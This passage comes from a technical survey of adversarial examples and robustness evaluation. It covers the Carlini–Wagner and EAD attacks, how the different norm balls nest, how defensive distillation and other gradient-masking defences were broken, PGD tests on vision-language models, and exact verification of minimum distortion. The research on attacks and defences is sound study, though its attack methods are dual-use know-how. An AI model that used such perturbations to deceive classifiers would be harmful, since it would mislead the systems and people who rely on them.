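The EAD paper also tested the L1 term with the tanh substitution and Adam, as in the original attack. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 then only reduced the average L1 distortion on MNIST from 22.46 to 22.27. With soft thresholding, the same increase reduced it from 22.63 to 13.56. The next table compares average distortions for random targets. Every attack succeeded on every image, and EAD kept the successful example with the lowest L1 distortion.

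| Attack | MNIST L1 | MNIST L2 | MNIST L-infinity | CIFAR-10 L1 | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 14.11 | 2.21 | 0.768 | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46 | 1.97 | 0.514 | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 71.39 | 3.47 | 0.227 | 33.30 | 0.680 | 0.018 |

Each attack does best in the norm it minimises. An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion in every norm, because the same perturbation can be measured in each, but the bound can be loose in norms the attack does not minimise. For CIFAR-10, the distortion of the Carlini–Wagner L2 examples is at least 2.2 times the minimum in L1 and at least 2.4 times the minimum in L-infinity. On ImageNet, EAD reduced the average L1 distortion from 232 to 41 but increased the L-infinity distortion from 0.03 to 0.29.

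These results might suggest that L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by capping the change to each intensity while keeping the L1 budget. They ran three L1 attacks, including versions of APGD and FMN, on six ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The budget was 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet. With a cap of 16/255, an attacker must change at least 64 intensities to use the full budget of 4.

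For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. At the tightest such cap, the median attack retained 97%, its largest change fell by 80%, and it spread its perturbation over nearly three times as many intensities. (Shirian and colleagues measure spread by the squared L1 length divided by the squared L2 length, which equals k when k intensities change equally.) So these attacks concentrate their changes more than success requires, at least on ordinary networks. But the attack must apply the cap during its search. On a CIFAR-10 network, FMN succeeded on 92% of images when it applied a cap of 16/255 during the search, but on only 4% when the researchers clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap.

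The uncapped success rates are an imperfect reference. On one ImageNet network, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A cap can only remove adversarial examples, so the uncapped search must have missed many.

On a network adversarially trained for L1 robustness, APGD kept over 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255. On two networks trained for L-infinity robustness, it kept less than 95% at every cap tested, up to 64/255. This makes sense because L-infinity training teaches a network to resist small changes to every pixel, and a cap limits the attack to such changes.

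The experiment also shows that L1 length is a poor measure of how visible a change is. On an ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 with the same L1 budget reduced the median LPIPS distance between the APGD images and the originals by 68%. LPIPS is a learned measure of visual similarity, and Shirian and colleagues caution that a lower value doesn't prove the change is invisible to people.

### How the norm balls nest

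For a perturbation of n intensities, the norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The left-hand inequalities become equalities when only one intensity changes, and the right-hand ones when all change equally. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, so an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains perturbations with an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. The largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of only 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255.

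These inequalities convert a certificate in one norm into a certificate in another. The table gives the largest radius that each CIFAR-10 certificate guarantees using only these inequalities.

| Certificate | L1 radius | L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, radius 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1.0/255 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

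An L-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees very little in L1 or L2, because an attacker in those norms can put the whole budget on one intensity and change it by more than eight levels. The L1 certificate covers an L0 attacker who may give up to four pixels any colour, since each pixel adds at most 3 to the L1 length. The L2 and L-infinity certificates don't cover even one such pixel. The L-infinity radius guaranteed by an L2 certificate also shrinks as images grow. For the ImageNet photographs, which have 268,203 intensities, an L2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only a quarter of a level.

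A network may be more robust than the converted certificate proves. But *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) reports that training for provable robustness in one norm had not given networks useful guarantees in others. It presents the first networks with non-trivial guarantees in L1, L2 and L-infinity at the same time.

Certificates in two norms can together guarantee robustness to more perturbations than either does alone. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, consider a CIFAR-10 classifier that is robust to L1 changes up to 12 and to L-infinity changes up to 8/255. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of these two balls has a radius of about 0.22, hardly more than the L1 ball provides on its own. For a linear classifier, the guarantee extends to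 the convex hull of the union, which also includes every line segment joining a point in one ball to a point in the other. This is because the decision boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, the segments between them do too. The L2 radius then rises to about 0.61.

A short argument from dual norms gives nearly the same number. For a linear classifier with weights w, each minimum distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of w. The square of the L2 norm of w is at most its L1 norm times its L-infinity norm, so the L2 distance is at least the geometric mean of the L1 and L-infinity distances, which here is √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61. ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, so for them this bound is a rule of thumb and not a certificate.

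### Is resisting the L2 attack enough?

Carlini and Wagner advise designers of defences to ensure robustness in L2 because, they argue, a defence that stops their L2 attack will also stop the other two. The L0 attack calls the L2 attack in each round, so it ends in the first round if the L2 attack finds no adversarial example at any distance. The L-infinity attack doesn't call the L2 attack, but it uses the same loss, so a defence that makes the loss useless would probably stop both.

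Most later defences increase the distance at which the L2 attack succeeds rather than stopping it altogether. The advice is useful for them only if robustness at some L2 radius implies robustness at useful radii in other norms. Scionis and colleagues tested this by attacking networks trained for one norm with strong combinations of attacks in each norm, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for eight of the 20 networks, each named after the first author of the work behind it.

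| Network | Training norm | L1, radius 12 | L2, radius 0.5 | L-infinity, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | L2 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 30.1 |
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 4.7 | 58.6 | 51.5 |
| Rade | L2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| Rade | L-infinity | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Wang | L-infinity | 10.4 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Jiang | L1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
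| Zhong | L0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

Engstrom's L2-trained network and Wang's network are almost equally robust in L2, at 70.4% and 70.3%. Wang's network is 38 points more robust in L-infinity and 17 points less robust in L1. An L2 evaluation would have shown neither difference, so the advice does not hold as a general rule about radii.

Robustness in one norm transfers to others to some extent. Robustness within an L2 ball of radius 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to 2.3/255 in L-infinity, yet the two L2-trained networks in the table still classify 30% and 44% of images correctly at 8/255. They also do far better in L1 than the L-infinity-trained networks from the same authors. L2 is therefore a sensible choice for someone who can test only one norm, because it lies between the extremes. An earlier MNIST experiment by Chen and colleagues also found some transfer. Retraining a network on 9,000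 Carlini–Wagner L2 examples increased the distance of later L2 attacks by 25% and that of L1 attacks by 10%. Retraining on EAD examples increased the L2 distance by 25% and the L1 distance by 21%.

The L1 accuracies of L-infinity-trained networks are low partly because the radius is large, and a smaller one would raise them. An L1 budget of 12 allows an attack to switch 12 intensities from black to full brightness. That change has an L2 length of 3.5, seven times the L2 radius in the table. However, *Auto-ART* (2026) also found L1 to be the weak point of L-infinity-trained networks. Across ten networks from RobustBench, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower in the worst norm than in L-infinity.

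Scionis and colleagues found that network rankings agreed more across norms on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they scored ten networks, all trained for L-infinity, over the whole range of radii. The same three networks were among the top four in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. A ranking in one norm may therefore carry over to others when the networks share a training norm. On CIFAR-10, where training norms varied, rankings often didn't carry over. The best network in L-infinity came 16th of 20 in L2, and the best in L0 came 18th in each of the other three norms.

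### Robustness to several norms at once

Union accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attacks in every chosen norm. As *S2O* (2026) points out, it can't exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm. Croce and Hein tested a small CIFAR-10 network trained for L-infinity, using the same radii as the table above. Its accuracy was 48.1% in L-infinity, 59.8% in L2 and 7.7% in L1, and its union accuracy was also 7.7%.

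Training can target the union directly. The simplest method attacks each training image in all three norms and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, which takes about three times as long as training for one norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes MSD, which combines the norms in a single attack. At every step, MSD tries the best move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. All three moves use the same gradient, so MSD takes about twice as long as single-norm training.

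Croce and Hein's own method, E-AT, alternates between L1 and L-infinity training and omits L2, relying on the geometry of the convex hull for L2 robustness. They retrained the small network with several methods, each for three more passes through the training images. E-AT raised the network's L1 accuracy from 7.7% to 48.7% and its L2 accuracy from 59.8% to 68.1%, while L-infinity accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. Union accuracy reached 42.2%, compared with 42.6% for MSD, which took almost twice as long. The rise in L2 accuracy without any L2 training suggests that the rule for linear classifiers is a reasonable guide here. With a much larger network, E-AT reached a union accuracy above 51%.

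Results are lower on datasets with more classes. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to one or more specialised subnetworks, reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%, although its network classifies 73.58% of unaltered images correctly.

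## Defensive distillation and the case for proofs

Carlini and Wagner first used their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to work well. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had reported that it cut the success rate of JSMA, the saliency-map attack, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, when JSMA could change up to 112 intensities per image. The defence changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

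### Training at a high temperature and testing at 1

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, by training a small network on the output probabilities of a large one. The softmax in this procedure has a temperature T, which divides every logit:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The cat photograph's logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 give 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at T = 100. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size:

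1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train the second network on these probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Classify new images with the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues argued that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the pixels. They expected the trained weights to preserve this lower sensitivity when the temperature was set back to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

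Training at a high temperature makes the logits larger, however. To output 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 for the cat at T = 100, a network needs logits such as 400, 250 and 50. Carlini and Wagner measured this growth by adding up the absolute values of each image's logits. The average sum was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

At T = 1, the softmax no longer scales down these large logits. They are a hundred times as large as the cat's original logits, so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

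Papernot and colleagues had themselves observed the tiny gradients. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as a sign of a smoother and therefore more robust network. But multiplying every logit by 100 also makes these gradients vanish, without moving the decision boundary.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

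Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities all failed because their gradients were zero. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS worked again when it used their logit-gap loss, and that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also restore its gradients.

JSMA also needed only small changes to break defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled MNIST network, the modified attack reached its target label 96.4% of the time and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so the higher success rate doesn't show that distillation made the network easier to attack.

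The size of the logits may not explain every failure. The version of JSMA that uses logits instead of the softmax output also failed. Carlini and Wagner point out that it weights changes in all logits equally. It won't increase a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if doing so also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw, but multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every candidate pixel pair's score by 10,000, so the attack would still choose the same pair. Distillation must therefore have changed the logits in some other way. The fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single step, also kept failing after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

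### The Carlini–Wagner attacks on distilled networks

The new attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives average distances for random targets, with T = 100 for the distilled networks.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

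Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This fairly summarizes the L0 results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 distance rose by 82% and the L-infinity distance by 77%. The distilled network may have been somewhat more robust, or the attack may have ended further from the minimum distortion. The distances are only upper bounds on that minimum, so they don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the network was still easy to fool. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each intensity by less than three of its 256 levels.

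Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as it had in the original study. There, it was 91% at T = 1, about 25% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. But the correlation between temperature and the average distance of the L2 attack was only −0.05. On MNIST, a higher temperature made JSMA fail without making the network more robust. Carlini and Wagner did not report the same test for CIFAR-10, where distillation had increased the distances most.

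### Transferring high-confidence examples

An adversarial example for one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore attack an ordinary network and submit the results to a defended one, without using the defended network's gradients. Examples that barely cross the first network's decision boundary may not cross the second's, so Carlini and Wagner raised the confidence parameter κ to push the examples further past the first boundary.

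Carlini and Wagner began with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from the first network to the second rose steadily with κ, coming close to 100% at about κ = 20. At that setting, the first network gives the target label about 500 million times the probability of the runner-up. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

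The higher κ requires larger perturbations, which would make sense if the distilled network's boundaries were somewhat further away. It could also mean that the ordinary and distilled networks were less alike. But the examples still fooled the distilled network, even though the attack never used its gradients. Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers test a new defence with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples from an undefended network.

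### Gradient masking in later defences

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* also describes it this way, and mentions a later version by Papernot's group that addressed the numerical problems. Carlini and Wagner urge designers to work out why an attack fails before treating the failure as evidence of robustness.

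Many later defences had the same weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a form of masking that follows from a defence's design. The new attacks broke six completely and the seventh partially. The attacks on defences that claimed L2 robustness used Carlini and Wagner's penalty formulation.

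One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel intensity with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in intensity usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The developers combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they ran the network but substituted a smoother function when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for a network with adversarial training alone.

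Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs before classifying them. Its developers had called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over random samples of these choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

They list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

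- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none.
- A much larger radius doesn't increase the success rate.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.

These checks don't catch every case. One remedy is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they examined from recent machine-learning conferences.

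They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Some developers had reused an adaptive attack on an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss whose maximum was not necessarily a misclassified image, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Most of the 13 defences provided no extra robustness. Many that included adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, because their developers had used a weak attack to generate the training examples.

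Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied, but they had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result can't be read as a failure rate for defences in general. They did not drop any defences after seeing the results. Their results still show that peer review and a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack were not enough to prevent large overestimates of robustness. They also conclude that no single attack would have broken all 13 defences. Resisting the Carlini–Wagner attack is therefore a minimum requirement for a defence and can't establish that the defence works.

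### Weak attacks on vision-language models

Some recent papers on robustness don't run the Carlini–Wagner attack. In 2026, Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack, and Scionis and colleagues left Carlini–Wagner out of the set of minimum-norm attacks they could combine. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos describe Carlini–Wagner as a stronger benchmark than the fast gradient sign attack, but they ran only PGD.

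The tests used two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer written questions about images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions at several L-infinity radii.

| Model | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.4 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8 | 33.0 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 31.4 |

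A radius of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Even the strongest attack might not reduce accuracy to zero, because a model can guess some answers from the wording of the question and the scoring accepted any answer that contained a correct one. But 51.4% is high enough to suggest that the attack often failed to find a harmful image. Llama's accuracy rose between 8/255 and 128/255, which also suggests that the search failed, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one.

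Fox and colleagues ran PGD for only 5 to 30 steps, depending on the radius, whereas Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000. Fox and colleagues also ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, where numbers below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ round to zero. Some gradients may therefore have rounded to zero, as they did in distilled networks.

At the largest radius, Llama's accuracy dropped by 10.2 points and LLaVA's by 36.0. Fox and colleagues emphasise this difference, but it doesn't show that Llama is more robust. Llama's accuracy in that run was already low before the attack, at 41.6%. Its developer, Meta, reports 75.2%, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own setup. A stronger attack could also change which model loses more accuracy.

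Switching to Carlini–Wagner would help only if the attack ran for enough steps. On ImageNet, the 100-step version that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues tried made the network look twice as robust as the full attack did.

### From broken defences to proofs

Athalye and colleagues describe an imbalance that motivates certified methods. An attacker needs only one successful method to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A certificate can show this because it holds for every attack, whereas a finite list of failed attacks cannot. The studies of 2018 and 2020 found that such lists had often misled the researchers who relied on them.

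Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that every attempt at a proof had needed approximations. The two later studies recommend better attacks, not proofs. We also can't infer from their counts how certified defences would have fared, because Athalye and colleagues deliberately left out two ICLR papers with provable claims. Stronger attacks, not proofs, exposed the broken defences. The record therefore shows that developers often tested their own defences badly, but not that careful testing always fails.

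Adversarial training is the main evidence that careful testing can work. In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues found only two ICLR defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Both were based on adversarial training, and they could not refute the claims for either. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. The other defence, cascade adversarial training, had been tested with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and its claimed accuracy was only 16% at a radius of 0.015. The new attacks reduced this to 15%. Ma and colleagues' later margin decomposition attack lowered the accuracy of standard adversarial training by less than a percentage point more than ordinary PGD had.

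This stability is good evidence that the remaining accuracy is mostly real, especially since the same attacks reduced the accuracy of other defences by tens of percentage points. The conclusion still depends on there being no much better attack, which researchers can check directly only for networks that a complete verifier can handle.

Avoiding that assumption can mean choosing a network that does worse under attack. Of Melis and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, the adversarially trained one did about four points better under AutoAttack but had almost no certified accuracy. Someone who trusts AutoAttack would choose it, while someone who needs a guarantee would have to choose the other, which was trained for easy verification.

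## How close the attacks come to the smallest perturbation

The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the minimum distortion, but the attack alone can't show whether that bound is 1% or 100% too high. For a very small network, a complete verifier can calculate the minimum distortion, which lets researchers measure the attack's error. For larger networks, they compare each attack's distance with the smallest distance found by any attack in a large pool.

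### Exact distances on a tiny MNIST network

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack with the exact smallest ones on an MNIST classifier. The network had 24 neurons per layer and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, but it labelled 97% of the digits correctly.

The exact answers came from Reluplex, a complete verifier for networks made of linear operations and ReLU units. Each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and checking whether it can produce a given label is a routine calculation. However, even 50 ReLUs have about 10¹⁵ combinations of states. Reluplex doesn't have to check them all, but it can still take too long.

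Carlini and colleagues took 10 test images and ran the attack for each of the 9 wrong labels. They then searched for a closer adversarial example as follows:

1. Set the upper end of the range to the attack's distance and the lower end to zero.
2. Use Reluplex to check whether any image within the midpoint distance has the target label.
3. If Reluplex finds one, lower the upper end. If it proves that none exists, raise the lower end to the midpoint.
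4. Repeat until the two ends are less than 0.001 apart.

If the attack's distance is 0.042, this takes about six checks. The table gives average distances for the searches that finished before the time limit, on the ordinary network and on an adversarially trained version.

| Network | Norm | Finished | Attack | Exact | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
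| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentage gaps of the individual searches, so it needn't match the ratio of the two average distances. Carlini and colleagues disregard the L1 result for the ordinary network because only six searches finished. In the other three rows, the attack came within about 12% of the exact distance on average.

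The searches that finished may not be typical. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L-infinity distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished searches but about 0.078 for the 52 that ran out of time. The true gap for those 52 is unknown. The study also adapted the attack to L1 and L-infinity, so the 12% doesn't necessarily apply to the original L2 attack.

### Why the attack misses closer examples

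Some of the attack's errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases, the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer to the original image than the one the attack found, because gradient descent had reached a local minimum. In the most extreme cases, the descent had initially moved away from the closest example. It did find that example when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards it, but random steps before the descent made little difference.

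The number of dimensions probably explains why. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/28. A random step therefore hardly moves the image towards the closest adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues found nearly the same final loss from 100,000 random starting points, but for the same reason, every start could have missed the same adversarial example.

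Trying every target label is not a reliable solution either, because when the attack did badly on an image for one target, it often did badly for other targets too. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact L-infinity distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's, so even the best of the nine targeted results would have been a loose upper bound on the smallest perturbation.

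### A proof that adversarial training helped

Exact distances can also show whether a defence has moved adversarial examples further away. The attack's distances left this open for the distilled CIFAR-10 network. Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 image–target pairs for which the L-infinity search had finished on both the network with adversarial training and the one without. Adversarial training increased the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result for these pairs, but the result doesn't prove that larger networks benefit as much.

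For the same pairs, the attack's distances rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack had overestimated the distances on both networks by similar proportions, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. An attack can therefore give a good estimate of relative robustness even when its distances are too long, provided that it overestimates them by about the same proportion on both networks. This condition did not hold for defensive distillation, and the comparison was badly misleading.

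The minimum distortion increased on average after adversarial training, but for 7 of the 35 pairs it fell, by an average of 12.8%. The adversarially trained network was also much easier for Reluplex to analyse, and Carlini and colleagues could not explain why. They suspected that fewer of its ReLUs switched between on and off as the image changed into the adversarial example, but found no significant difference between the networks.

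### What exact search finds when PGD fails

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, presented an exact method that was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimum L-infinity distortions. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input z and output v, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A switch a, which must be 0 or 1, then describes the ReLU exactly:

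$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le u\,a, \qquad v \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

The first and third conditions force v to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force v to equal z when a = 1. A ReLU needs no switch if its input can't change sign anywhere in the norm ball, and in a small ball this is true of most ReLUs. One MNIST network had 4,804 ReLUs, but only about 121 per image needed a switch at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image.

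For five MNIST networks, it either found an adversarial example or proved robustness for every test image. The next table compares their exact robust accuracy with PGD's estimate, in per cent. Four networks shared a convolutional design and a training method that makes robustness easier to prove, but each was trained for a different radius. The fifth was fully connected and adversarially trained. The last column gives the share of breakable images that PGD missed, excluding images the network mislabelled without any attack.

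| Network | L-infinity radius | No attack | PGD | Exact | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 11 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 18 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 21 |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 43 |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 12 |

Because PGD misses some adversarial examples, it overestimates robust accuracy by less than a percentage point at a radius of 0.1, but by almost 10 points at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues did not run the Carlini–Wagner attack, so these numbers measure the error of PGD, a fixed-budget attack.

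Tjeng and colleagues also sorted the breakable images by their exact minimum distortion. PGD, run once from a random point, nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum distortion approached the radius of the ball. In such cases, adversarial examples probably occupy only a small part of the ball near its surface, and few starting points lead there. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the radius, which would make it appear robust to PGD when it is not.

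A minimum-norm attack is less sensitive to this problem because it has no fixed radius. If an image's minimum distortion is 0.099 and the attack returns 0.101, the distance is only 2% too large. If a fixed-budget attack at radius 0.1 makes a similar error, it finds no adversarial example, and the evaluation counts the image as robust.

Training can affect the time an exact search takes more than network size does. When Tjeng and colleagues used adversarial training on the convolutional design with 4,804 ReLUs, about 546 ReLUs per image needed a switch, and the average search time rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds. Some searches ran out of time, so robust accuracy could only be placed between 92.79% and 95.79%. But on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to make proofs easier, the search ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. PGD had reduced this network's accuracy to 23.48% at a radius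 of 8/255, and the exact search showed that its robust accuracy was between 22.40% and 22.71%.

### A substitute for the true minimum

Exact search for the smallest perturbation is too hard on most networks in public robustness rankings, as it was on Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the true minimum with the smallest distance that any attack in a pool finds for each image.

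Their score is based on the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the radius. The curve starts at the network's accuracy on unaltered images and drops each time the radius reaches the distance of another image's adversarial example. A stronger attack finds shorter distances, so its curve drops sooner and has a smaller area beneath it. Let A_a be the area for attack a and A_best the area for the pool's best distances, both measured from radius 0 to the radius ε₀ at which the pool has broken every image. If ρ₀ is the accuracy without an attack, the optimality score is

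$$\text{optimality}(a) = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}} .$$

Suppose a network mislabels one of five images without any attack, and the pool's best distances for the other four are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The area is the average distance with the mislabelled image counted as zero, so A_best is 2.1/5 = 0.42. If an attack finds 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, its area up to ε₀ = 1.0 is 2.3/5 = 0.46, because the 1.1 counts as 1.0. The box ρ₀ε₀ has an area of 0.8, so the score is (0.8 − 0.46)/(0.8 − 0.42) = 0.34/0.38, or about 89%. An attack scores 100% if it matches the pool's best distance on every image, and zero if it finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀.

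The score doesn't measure the percentage by which the attack's distances are too long. If the fourth image's best distance were 3.0 and the attack found 3.1, its distances would still be 0.1 too long on three images, but its score would be 97%. A single very robust image can therefore raise the scores of all attacks that break the other images.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack in AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of known attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, and left some of the weaker implementations out of the ImageNet tests. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for roughly 1,000 gradient steps. After that, the benchmark returned gradients of zero. It kept the adversarial example closest to the original image, even if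 the attack's own code would have returned a later one that was farther away.

The table gives L2 optimality scores, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 for the five Carlini–Wagner implementations and the best version of DDN, which uses a changing radius instead of a weight c. The five networks are an ordinary one, one trained for certification, one trained adversarially in a way meant to generalise to unseen attacks, one that masks gradients, and one trained with adversarial training and data augmentation. AttackBench's overall score is the average over these networks, and the ranks are based on this score across all 42 L2 implementations.

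| Implementation | Ordinary | Certification | Unseen attacks | Masked gradients | Augmented | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
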